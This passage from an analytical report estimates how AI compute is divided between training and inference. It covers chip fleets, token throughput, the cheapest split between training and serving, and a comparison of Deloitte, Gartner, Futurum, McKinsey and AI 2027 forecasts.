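The 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's capacity estimate come to about 8.6 million H100e if both types of chip are rated at 2.53 H100e, like the GB200. Anthropic's 365,000 H100e would be 4% of that total. With a model like Kimi K2.6, they could process between 2.7 and 7.6 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of requests. Exponential View's count for the entire world is 5 billion tokens a second.

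Anthropic serves only a fraction of the world's tokens, so its chips must be producing far fewer tokens than the usage method implies. One reason is probably that its models are larger than Kimi K2.6. No outsider knows by how much, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make a GPT-5.5 token almost four times as expensive to produce. Faster service for each user, which requires smaller batches, and chips left idle at quiet times also reduce output, and are easier to observe. The worldwide token count may also be too low.

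The spending method is more reliable for estimating how many chips a company uses today, because the costs come from accounts and outsiders can check the price against the size of the fleet. It doesn't measure what the chips produce. The usage method is still necessary for long-range forecasts, because a change such as the spread of agents shows up in tokens per task before it shows up in company accounts.

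### Cheaper inference and greater use

A provider can cut the compute per task with better software, smaller models and better chips. One software technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times in the Kimi example.

Prices have fallen much faster than any one technique could explain. Epoch AI found that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This overstates the savings on a typical request, because users tend to move to newer models instead of staying with last year's performance at a lower price. The effect on chips depends on how much more people use:

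change in compute = change in use ÷ change in efficiency

If efficiency triples, demand for chips falls by a third when use doubles but rises by two-thirds when use grows fivefold. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal.

So far, growth in use has outpaced efficiency gains at the companies with published figures. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, while its serving costs rose 2.3-fold. If its prices per unit of work stayed the same, each unit cost about a sixth as much to serve, and the company still needed more compute. Some of the wider margin may come from higher prices or a change in accounting. Google's Sundar Pichai said in July 2026 that engineering work had brought the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch, while use of the company's models kept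 growing.

Chip rents also suggest that use has grown faster than efficiency. If efficiency had grown faster, providers would need fewer chips and rents should fall, but the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in early 2026. Research adds to demand for the same chips, so the increase may not be due to inference alone.

None of this evidence measures how much of the extra use came from lower prices. Models became more capable during the same months, and companies added them to more products, which would have increased use even at constant prices. To separate these effects, analysts would need to know how many tokens customers bought before and after a provider changed the price of an unchanged model. Providers have this data but do not publish it.

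Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts slower growth, with agents raising token use 24-fold by 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year if the period starts in 2026. Epoch AI's capacity trend of 3.4-fold a year would compound to 134-fold over the same four years. If both were right, each token would need 5.6 times as much compute to keep the chips equally busy. Larger models and longer requests could raise compute per token that much, but otherwise the two figures imply a large surplus of chips by 2030. Goldman Sachs is writing for investors, and its prediction is far below the growth Google has reported so far.

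### Chips that suit inference

Analysts usually measure chip supply in H100 equivalents (H100e), which understates how quickly inference capacity is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

Each H100e in the world's stock could therefore do about 77% more agentic work than a year before. A forecast that still used last year's tokens per H100e would overstate the chips needed for agents by 77% after one year and, if the trend continued, by a factor of three after two. The gain is this large because agents' long conversations depend on memory, and it would be smaller for work that depends more on arithmetic, such as prefill for short requests.

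### Daily peaks and idle chips

Demand for chatbots and coding tools follows the working day, and providers can't store tokens made at night for use in the morning. They also can't add capacity at short notice, since loading a large model onto more chips takes minutes, so they keep enough chips ready for the busiest hour. In *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, Zhu (2026) found that the busiest hour of the day on a public marketplace for inference had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A fleet sized for that peak is busy 69% of the time on average, or 63% if the provider adds a 10% safety margin.

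How this affects the Anthropic estimate depends on how the company accounts for idle hours. If cost of revenue includes them, 365,000 H100e at 63% utilisation did the work of 230,000 running continuously. If Anthropic lends idle chips to researchers and charges those hours to R&D, serving would need about 580,000 H100e at the busiest time of day. That is over 40% of the fleet its bill implies, although serving accounts for at most 27% of the bill. Anthropic's peak may differ from one measured on a single marketplace, especially as its customers work in many time zones.

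Providers fill quiet hours with work that can wait. The largest ones offer batch processing, which returns results within a day, at half the normal price. Zhu notes that this discount stays the same however busy the fleet is. In a simulated week on 512 chips, varying prices with spare capacity raised the provider's profit by 7.4% compared with the fixed discount. Agents that can work overnight should make quiet hours easier to fill, so part of the growth in tokens may need no new chips.

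Uneven use also affects forecasts in gigawatts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Patel and colleagues showing that training leaves only about 3% of power capacity spare at its peaks, because thousands of chips work in step, while inference leaves about 21%. With software to limit the rare surges, an operator could run about 30% more inference servers on the same power supply, so each gigawatt can support more chips at a site that mainly serves users.

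### Demand that providers can't meet

When chips are scarce, the tokens a provider serves are a measure of its capacity:

observed use = the smaller of demand and capacity

Suppose customers want 200 units of inference a day but the provider can supply only 100. If it adds 50% more chips, use rises by 50% although demand has not changed. A forecast that extended this growth would be too high once use reached 200 units and stopped rising. Treating the original 100 units as total demand would also be a mistake, since customers wanted twice that. A similar shortage may explain why Google's API traffic and the world's agentic inference capacity both grew about 4.6-fold in a year, since a provider short of chips can't serve tokens much faster than it adds capacity. With only one provider to compare, the match could also be a coincidence.

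Anthropic says that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply, and Google said in July 2026 that its supply was constrained. In October Pichai said Google was still adding capacity to keep up, and that its new model Gemini 4 Argon had attracted far heavier use than Gemini 3 despite limited supply. Both companies also ration access, which hides demand because token counts leave out the use lost when people give up or send shorter requests. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. According to Rijo, Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts on 9 October without giving a reason.

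Companies have an interest in telling investors that they cannot keep up with demand, and Pichai presented the shortage as a sign of momentum. Their spending is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for expensive short-term chips in the third quarter of 2026 would make little sense if it had spare capacity.

The shortage of inference capacity is also partly Anthropic's choice, because it uses about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal work. Moving a tenth of all its compute to customers would increase serving capacity by more than a third. To forecast how much inference customers would buy, forecasters therefore have to estimate both how many chips developers will have and how they will divide them. Goldman Sachs expected in May 2026 that the wider chip shortage would last another 12 to 18 months.

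## Is there a reason to expect equal spending on training and inference?

A developer can improve a model's answers either by training the model more or by using more compute for each answer. Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that the cheapest mix usually involves spending similar amounts on both.

Erdil started from the coincidence that training a model took about as much computation as generating a year of OpenAI's output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model therefore took about as much computation as generating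 30 trillion tokens.

### Three ways to trade training for inference

A developer can reduce the compute needed for each answer by training a smaller model on more text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token and inference about 2, so a model with a tenth of the weights needs a tenth of the compute to run. For a fixed amount of training compute, models learn most from about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called the Chinchilla rule after a DeepMind model. Developers now use far more tokens per weight than this. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, nearly 290 per weight. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that models' size relative to the size the Chinchilla rule implies was halving about every 15 months.

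Longer reasoning and repeated sampling work in the opposite direction, saving training compute by using more inference. In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same question many times and a checker picks out a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *m* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. Repeated attempts are only useful if checking the answers takes little compute, as it does for a program that has to pass tests.

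Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much compute such techniques can shift. The table converts their results into an exchange rate, *k*, where cutting inference compute tenfold requires 10^*k* times as much training compute. The last row uses Ruiloba Portilla's data on recent models.

| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute | *k* |
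|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model, more data | 16× more | 5× less | 1.7 |
| Removing weights after training (image models) | 5× more | 10× less | 0.7 |
| Many samples, costly checking | 10× less | 28× more | 0.7 |
| Many samples, cheap checking (extrapolated) | 1,000× less | 1,000,000× more | 0.5 |
| Searching ahead in a board game, weak play | 10× less | 40× more | 0.6 |
| Searching ahead in a board game, strong play | 40× less | 13× more | 1.5 |
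| Longer reasoning on science questions | 10× less | 14× more tokens | 0.9 |

The figure for longer reasoning needs two adjustments. Ruiloba Portilla found that models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times their training compute reached with 111,300. That is a 14-fold difference, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, not 1.4 as Ruiloba Portilla gives. The comparison also counts tokens, not compute, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the weights, so inference compute would rise only 4.5-fold and *k* would be about 1.5.

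Developers can also combine the techniques. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models that used the same training compute and the same inference compute per token served. A model with 37 million weights, trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, could make 27 attempts at each question, while a model with 455 million weights trained by the Chinchilla rule could make about two. The small model solved 49.9% of a word-prediction test and the larger one solved 27.3%, with a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The experiment does not show how to divide money between training and inference, because the two budgets were fixed separately. All the models had fewer than a billion weights.

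### Deriving the cheapest split

Let *T* be the cost of training a model, *c* the cost of each query and *N* the number of queries the model will answer before its developer replaces it. Quality stays the same as long as *T* × *c*^*k* equals some constant *Q*, so the total cost is:

*T* + *Nc* = *Q* ÷ *c*^*k* + *Nc*

The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to *c* is zero:

−*kQ* ÷ *c*^(*k*+1) + *N* = 0

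Since *Q* ÷ *c*^*k* is *T*, this means that *kT* ÷ *c* = *N*, or:

*Nc* ÷ *T* = *k*

Spending on inference should therefore be *k* times spending on training. If *k* is 1, the two are equal however many queries there are, but the number of queries still affects the total budget and the design of the model. For example, when *k* is 1, a developer that expects 100 times as many queries should spend ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on each query.

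Erdil gives the example of a developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. If *k* is 1, the developer could use ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference, which would cut the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 with no loss of quality.

The next table shows how the answer depends on *k*. It starts with a model that costs $100 million to train and one cent per query to run, and will answer 100 billion queries.

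| Plan | Training | Cost per query | Inference | Total | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | 1 cent | $1,000 million | $1,100 million | 91% |
| Cheapest if *k* = 0.5 | $271 million | 0.14 cents | $136 million | $407 million | 33% |
| Cheapest if *k* = 1 | $316 million | 0.32 cents | $316 million | $632 million | 50% |
| Cheapest if *k* = 2 | $292 million | 0.58 cents | $585 million | $877 million | 67% |

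Across most of the measured range of *k*, inference takes between a third and two-thirds of the money in the cheapest plan. For one kind of spending to be more than ten times the other, *k* would have to be below 0.1 or above 10, and none of the techniques has a *k* close to either value.

However, a developer loses little by missing the ideal split slightly. If *k* is 1, spending twice as much on training as on inference raises the total cost only 6% above the minimum. A four-to-one split raises it 25% above the minimum, and a ten-to-one split 74%. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that either use will shrink to a few percent of compute, but a weak reason to expect an exactly equal split.

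The exchange rate only has to hold near the developer's current choices, but every technique for trading training compute against inference compute has limits. In the Chinchilla formula, training a smaller model on more data cuts inference compute about five-fold at most. Erdil considers these limits the most plausible reason his conclusion could fail. If developers exhaust the known techniques and demand keeps growing, inference will take most of the compute because they will have no way left to reduce it.

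### Spending since 2024

OpenAI's 2025 spending fits the argument, since inference made up between 36% and 58% of the total, or 0.6 to 1.4 times as much as research. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, serving customers cost at most half as much as research and internal use. If the argument applies to that split, *k* would have to be 0.5 or lower, and 0.5 is the bottom of the measured range.

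At Anthropic, the upper limit on serving's share also fell from 49% to 34% in a year, while revenue rose 14-fold. The formula doesn't depend on the number of queries, so this growth should not have changed the split unless *k* changed. The new limit is still consistent with the looser claim that training and serving costs stay within a factor of ten of each other. Serving's share at Z.ai is 5%, which is outside that range, but a company with so few customers may be training for queries it expects years later.

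### Short-lived models

Developers replace their models within months, so each model answers fewer queries than it would if it lasted longer. That alone does not change the split between training and inference spending, because the formula holds for any number of queries. A developer that expects a model to last six months should train it less.

Timing does change the split, because a developer pays to train a model before customers use it, and then serves that model while training a more expensive successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A company spends $1 billion training a model in one year. The next year, it spends $1 billion serving that model and $10 billion training its successor. Inference is only 9% of the company's compute spending in the second year, even though each model's costs are split evenly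 between training and inference.

If training comes before serving by a fixed delay, the ratio in the company's accounts is:

inference ÷ training = *k* ÷ (growth in training spending during the delay)

Anthropic's research compute grew about five-fold in a year. If six months pass between training a model and serving it, research compute grew 2.2-fold in that time, so inference would be 31% of the total even with *k* at 1. OpenAI's research spending grew about 1.8-fold in 2025, and the same calculation gives 43%. Both results fit the companies' figures, so one exchange rate could explain both splits once growth is included. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies whose figures have wide ranges, and the six-month delay is a guess. If this explanation is right, inference's share should rise when growth in research spending slows.

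### Competition between developers

Minimising cost assumes that a developer has already set a target for how good its model should be. Competition pushes developers to raise that target. In the formula, a higher target raises the cost-minimising spending on training and inference by the same proportion, so competition over quality does not by itself change the split.

Competition favours training if customers will not accept slower or more expensive answers, because training is then the only way to improve quality. Some research also benefits later models, and the formula leaves out that benefit. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer can spend $10 on inference, earn $50 from it and put all the profit into training. That would make inference 20% of the developer's compute spending.

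Amodei argues that diminishing returns limit how much of its compute budget a company should spend on research. He assumes that a model improves with the logarithm of the compute used to develop it. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the budget then gives 1.4 times as much research compute, but only about a seventh of the improvement that ten times as much would bring. A company that spent everything on training would also have no revenue to buy next year's chips, while one that stopped training would soon lose its customers to better models. Amodei concludes that research should take a substantial share, "not 5%, not 95%", and uses half as a round number.

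This second argument for a roughly even split does not depend on *k*, but it is less precise, since a research share of 30% or 80% would fit it equally well. At Anthropic, the research share was at least 66% in the half-year when he said this.

### Experiments and final training runs

The formula treats *T* as the cost of producing one model, but final training runs use only a minority of research compute. Whether inference spending exceeds training spending can therefore depend on whether *T* includes the rest. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference, by the lower of the two estimates. That was 3.8 times the estimated $480 million cost of its final runs, but 0.36 times its $5 billion of research spending. Erdil's original comparison of training with a year of ChatGPT's output counted only the tokens in a final run.

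Some of the other research belongs in *T*. If a larger final run requires proportionally larger tests, the cost of those tests rises with model quality, just as the run's cost does. But experiments that discover better methods make every later model cheaper or better, so a developer may do them even when its final runs are shrinking, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Company accounts don't separate the two kinds of experiment. This makes any test of the argument much weaker, because the same company can be above or below an even split depending on how much of its research the analyst counts in *T*.

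### Chips ordered in advance

The formula also assumes that the developer can buy exactly the compute it needs, whereas in practice developers order most of it a year or more ahead. A fixed budget does not change the best split, since the same ratio gives the highest quality for that budget. But the developer chooses the size of its model before it knows how many people will use it. Amodei says that the company picks the total and demand then determines the split. If demand is lower than expected, research gets the spare chips and the company makes a loss. If demand is higher, inference leaves less compute for research and the company makes a profit.

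Anthropic's experience in 2026 only partly fits this. On Amodei's account, unmet demand for Claude should have left less compute for research, yet research and internal work kept about two-thirds of the total. Demand set an upper limit on inference, but management chose how much of that demand to meet.

A shortage can also make the split of computing power very uneven while spending stays evenly split. If the price of inference chips doubles and the price of training chips stays the same, the formula still divides the money the same way, but the developer gets half as many chip-hours for inference.

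### Reinforcement learning and the exchange rate

Reinforcement learning changes *k* because its returns differ from those of pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that a ten-fold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as a three-fold increase in inference, which makes *k* about 2 for this part of training. For pretraining, he cites estimates that a 100-fold increase improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference, which makes *k* about 0.67.

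The effect of more reinforcement learning on a developer's total training bill depends on how much of the bill already goes to it. In Ord's example, the ten-fold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and its successor o3 raised total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, and improved the model as much as tripling inference would have. The exchange rate *k* for that step was below 0.1, so the extra training was cheap for the improvement it gave. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another ten-fold increase multiplies the training bill by 5.5, and *k* for the same improvement is about 1.5.

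A developer that could adjust everything would divide its money in proportion to what each use contributes. Measured in units of inference, Ord's figures give pretraining a weight of 1.5, reinforcement learning 0.5 and inference 1. The cheapest plan would then spend half the money on pretraining, a sixth on reinforcement learning and a third on inference. This split is equivalent to a *k* of 0.5 for training as a whole and is close to Anthropic's. The calculation assumes that the three weights stay constant and that gains in one area don't affect the others.

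Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning relies on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. In a separate study at much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. If returns to reinforcement learning were twice Ord's figure, its weight in the formula would be 1, and inference's share of spending in the cheapest plan would fall to 29%. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5–10-fold a year. This makes inference cheaper for users, but in the formula, an efficiency gain that applies equally to every model doesn't change the split between training and inference.

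Training may also make inference itself more productive, which a constant *k* cannot represent. Ord notes that reinforcement learning allowed o1 to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long as before. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar effect in a simple mathematical model, where the share of questions that a system still fails after *m* attempts is proportional to:

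*m*^(−*β*)

The exponent *β* grows with training and then levels off at a limit set by how many very hard questions the task contains. Ten attempts cut failures by half when *β* is 0.3 and by three-quarters when it is 0.6. Levi's rule is to favour training until *β* stops growing, and then to spend on more attempts. The exchange rate *k* starts low and rises with training, so the best share for inference rises too.

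Levi found the same pattern in two small experiments, one on classifying images and one in which a small language model learned school mathematics from a larger model's solutions. The theory covers only the training of a model's final layer and assumes that a task's difficulty is fixed. It also splits one budget between training and repeated attempts at a question, without spreading the cost of training over billions of queries. It therefore can't give a percentage split for a company like Anthropic. The theory does suggest that a *k* measured on today's models may be too low for later ones, unless developers keep moving to harder tasks where training can still contribute more.

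## What do published forecasts say about the split, and why do they disagree?

Most forecasts for the whole AI market put inference at more than half of compute or spending this decade, with shares between 55% and 72%. In the most detailed forecast for a single leading developer, however, the share of compute that serves customers falls from a third in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. Much of this disagreement arises because forecasters count different things.

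### One estimate and its source

Deloitte, a consulting and accounting firm, wrote in late 2025 that inference had grown from a third of all AI compute in 2023 to half in 2025, and would reach about two-thirds in 2026. The only source it gives for these shares is *Scaling AI without breaking the grid*, a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, who runs the chip company SambaNova. Liang wrote that training had outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be level in 2025 and inference to lead from 2026. He cited no data and did not say who shared the consensus. Deloitte's share for 2025 was therefore a prediction from the start of that year, and the two-thirds figure for 2026 does not appear in Liang's article.

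Liang had a commercial interest in the shift, since Deloitte lists SambaNova among the makers of chips optimised for inference. His article also wrongly converts New York City's electricity use of 55 terawatt-hours a year into 10,000 gigawatt-hours a day, when the correct figure is about 150.

In TechRadar's *Enterprise IT infrastructure isn't built for AI inference*, the chief executive of Megaport, which sells network connections, presents Deloitte's prediction for 2026 as fact, citing Deloitte for the claim that inference already accounts for roughly two-thirds of compute.

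Epoch AI's fleet estimates allow a rough test of whether Deloitte's shares are possible. The five frontier developers had about 38% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, so:

world's inference share = 38% × frontier developers' share + 62% × everyone else's share

If frontier developers used 40% of their chips to serve customers, everyone else had to use 56% of theirs for inference to bring the world's share to half, and would have to use 83% to bring it to two-thirds. Both are possible, because a company that runs recommenders or somebody else's open-weight model may do little training. But no one has published a measurement of how everyone else uses their chips, so Deloitte's figures are at best a reasonable guess.

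### Forecasts in dollars

Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, defines its market more narrowly. In August it forecast that customers would spend $42.3 billion in 2026 on "AI-optimised infrastructure as a service", or renting AI chips, with the networks and storage around them, from a cloud company. Inference accounts for $23.3 billion of this, or 55%, and training for $19 billion. Gartner expects inference to reach 59% of a $66.1 billion market in 2027. Gartner (2025) had earlier forecast that inference's share would be above 65% in 2029.

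Gartner counts recommendation engines and fraud detection as inference, as well as chatbots. According to CIO Dive, Gartner's analyst describes inference as the operational side of AI, where trained models produce responses, recommendations and decisions. These numbers are also easily garbled. The summary of the August announcement gives 55% as the growth rate of inference-driven spending, while the text below gives it as inference's share.

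This market is a small part of AI spending. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.59 trillion of AI spending of all kinds in 2026, more than 45% of it on infrastructure. Rented AI chips account for less than 4% of that infrastructure spending. The market also seems to leave out most of what frontier developers rent. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025, more than Gartner's $21.5 billion for all customers that year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which also exceeds Gartner's entire market. Gartner's 55% therefore probably describes ordinary businesses, which have less reason than OpenAI to train large models.

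Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) gives inference a higher share and has it overtaking training earlier. Futurum, another research firm, compares spending on training with spending on managed inference, in which the provider runs the model for the customer. Inference rose from 26.1% of the total in 2022 to match training in 2024, and reached 58.6% in 2025, when customers spent $23.1 billion on it and $16.3 billion on training. The 2030 forecast of 71.7% follows from growth of 35.8% a year for inference and 21% for training.

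Market forecasts in dollars can overstate the share of chips that do inference, because customers' payments for managed inference include the provider's profit. That profit can be large, as Anthropic's accounts show. If providers kept half of what they charged for inference in 2025 and a quarter of what they charged for training, the compute would have cost $11.6 billion for inference and $12.2 billion for training. Inference's share would then have been 49% instead of 58.6%.

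Both firms sell their full forecasts to technology companies. In its announcement, Futurum advises vendors to compete now on the cost and speed of inference, so a clear crossover is more useful to its clients than an ambiguous one.

### Forecasts in gigawatts

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* estimates the electric capacity that the world's data centres need. The table shows its December 2025 figures and the shares calculated from them.

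| Use | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 20.9 GW | 93.3 GW | 35% |
| AI training | 23.1 GW | 62.2 GW | 22% |
| Everything else in data centres | 38.3 GW | 63.5 GW | 11% |
| Inference as a share of AI | 47.5% | 60% | |
| Inference as a share of all data centres | 25% | 43% | |

According to McKinsey's summary, inference will overtake training "by 2030". At the growth rates in the table, the two are already level in 2026, the year Gartner expects inference to lead. The summary also puts inference at 30–40% of all data-centre demand in 2030, but the accompanying chart shows more than 40%. This may be because the chart covers the world, while the summary opens with American data centres.

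McKinsey's total for AI in 2025, 44 gigawatts, is about twice what the chips themselves could draw. The roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of that year would need about 21 gigawatts of IT power if they were as efficient as OpenAI's fleet. Cooling adds to that, but not enough to double it. McKinsey may be counting capacity that companies have leased but not yet filled.

Rod Evans, an Nvidia vice-president, expects inference to account for about 60% of "all workloads" by 2030, according to Gibson's report from Vertiv Week, a conference in Zagreb for people who build and equip data centres. This matches McKinsey's figure for inference as a share of AI, but if "all workloads" includes conventional computing, the comparable McKinsey figure is 43%. Evans also expects token use to grow 24-fold, to 118 quadrillion by 2030, but Gibson doesn't say what period the total covers. If it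 is a year, Google alone was already processing tokens at a third of that rate in May 2026.

Nvidia sells chips for both training and inference, so it has more interest in total demand than in the split. Deloitte relies on an Nvidia article for two of its main claims about total demand. These are that all the post-training done on a model uses 30 times as much compute as the original training, and that long reasoning uses more than 100 times as much as a simple answer. Deloitte then argues that the shift to inference will not reduce the need for expensive chips in large data centres.

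### Starting from the supply of chips

The compute forecast in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, first estimates how many chips the industry can make, then how many the leading developer will get, and finally how that developer will use them.

The first step is to multiply the chip area produced each year, counted in H100-sized chips, by the average computing speed per unit of area. For 2026, 16 million H100-sized chips at 1.64 times the H100's performance give about 25 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

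| Year | H100-sized chips made | Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | H100e made | World stock at year end | AI data-centre power | AI data-centre spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.90 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 9 GW | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | 15 GW | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | 29 GW | $600 billion |
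| 2027 | 25 million | 2.40 | 60 million | 100 million | 62 GW | $1 trillion |

Two components limit production until 2027: high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. AI 2027 expects manufacturers to double their raw capacity for both every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Chip production therefore grows about 1.65-fold a year, and a 1.35-fold annual improvement in efficiency raises growth to about 2.25-fold in H100 equivalents (H100e).

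Silicon wafers become the limit later. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. They would use up to 40% by 2027. AI 2027 expects growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25-fold a year after that.

Other forecasters reach similar growth rates by different methods. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extends the historical trend and gets 2.3-fold annual growth in total installed capacity. Epoch AI also reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year. Combined with the usual 30% annual gain in compute per dollar, that suggests 2.2-fold annual growth in compute.

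The forecasts diverge after 2027. If AI 2027 is right about wafers, the world stock would grow from 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 to about 660 million at the end of 2030. If it grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would reach 1.2 billion.

Deloitte forecasts much faster growth, with all AI compute increasing four to five times a year until 2030. The study it cites is about the power needed for frontier training, and Epoch AI uses that growth rate for the largest training runs. Over five years, 4.5-fold annual growth would multiply the world's AI compute by more than 1,800, while Epoch AI's rate for installed capacity would multiply it by 64.

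### Dividing the leading developer's compute

In the second step, AI 2027 gives its leading developer, modelled on OpenAI, a share of the world's compute that rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. The company's average fleet grows from 250,000 H100e in 2024 to 4 million in 2026 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027.

The third step divides this fleet among six uses. AI 2027 describes this part of the forecast as a best guess.

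| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring other models | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

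The 2027 figures depend on AI agents taking over much of the research. When agents can produce ideas easily, the company needs more chips to test them, so experiments grow to more than a third of its compute. The share used to run the agents stays at 6%, because running more of them would take chips away from the experiments. The company also delays the release of its best models while it uses them internally, which reduces the share for customers. Even so, the compute used to serve customers grows from about 75,000 H100e in 2024 to 2 million at the end of 2027.

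AI 2027's estimate that training runs used 40% of compute in 2024 is hard to justify. Its supporting example is 100,000 H100s doing four months of pretraining and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, which would use only 22% of the year's compute for a company with an average of 250,000 H100s.

AI 2027's forecast is very different if inference means every use in which chips run a finished model. By this definition, synthetic data, research agents, serving and monitoring together take 56% of the developer's compute in 2024, 54% in 2026 and 45% at the end of 2027. If half of the compute for post-training also counts as inference, the share is 66% in 2026 and 55% at the end of 2027. So AI 2027 can match Deloitte's figure of about two-thirds of compute for inference in 2026, while forecasting that only 28% will serve customers.

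### One training run as a share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a much smaller number for training, estimating that one frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it is running. The estimate leaves out experiments, other developers' runs and the rest of the year, so it isn't training's share of AI compute.

Later evidence supports the estimate. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s, those chips made up about 1.6% of the 16 million H100e running at the start of 2026. Research as a whole takes far more computing power. If the five frontier developers used 60% of their chips for research, that was 3.7 million H100e, or 23% of the 16 million, not counting anyone else's training.

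The same projections imply that one training run will take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, while installed capacity grows 64-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. A run as long as those of 2025 would then need 39% of the world's chips, and a run three times as long would need 13%. Capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate these shares would be 21% and 7%.

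Epoch AI does not use these trends to forecast the split between training and inference. It expects running a model over its lifetime to take about as much compute as training it, in line with the argument for equal spending.

### Different definitions and different futures

The table sets the forecasts side by side. The shares for McKinsey, and AI 2027's wider measure of inference, are calculated from their figures.

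| Source | What is counted | Unit | Year | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | All AI compute, with no definition | Not stated | 2023, 2025, 2026 | 33%, 50%, 67% |
| Gartner, August 2026 | AI chips rented from cloud companies | Dollars | 2026, 2027 | 55%, 59% |
| Gartner, October 2025 | AI chips rented from cloud companies | Dollars | 2029 | Over 65% |
| Futurum Group | Managed inference and training services | Dollars | 2022, 2025, 2030 | 26%, 59%, 72% |
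| McKinsey | AI data centres | Gigawatts | 2025, 2030 | 47.5%, 60% |
| McKinsey | All data centres | Gigawatts | 2025, 2030 | 25%, 43% |
| Nvidia's Evans, in Gibson | "All workloads" | Not stated | 2030 | About 60% |
| AI 2027 | Serving customers, leading developer | H100e | 2024, 2026, late 2027 | 33%, 28%, 13% |
| AI 2027 | All running of finished models, leading developer | H100e | 2024, 2026, late 2027 | 56%, 54%, 45% |

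Forecasts of inference's share for 2026 range from 28% to 67%, and different definitions could explain the whole gap. The customers in Gartner's forecast are mostly not frontier developers, and AI 2027's lower figure leaves out inference done for research. A frontier developer could use 28% of its chips to serve customers while businesses spend 55% of their budget for rented computing power on inference.

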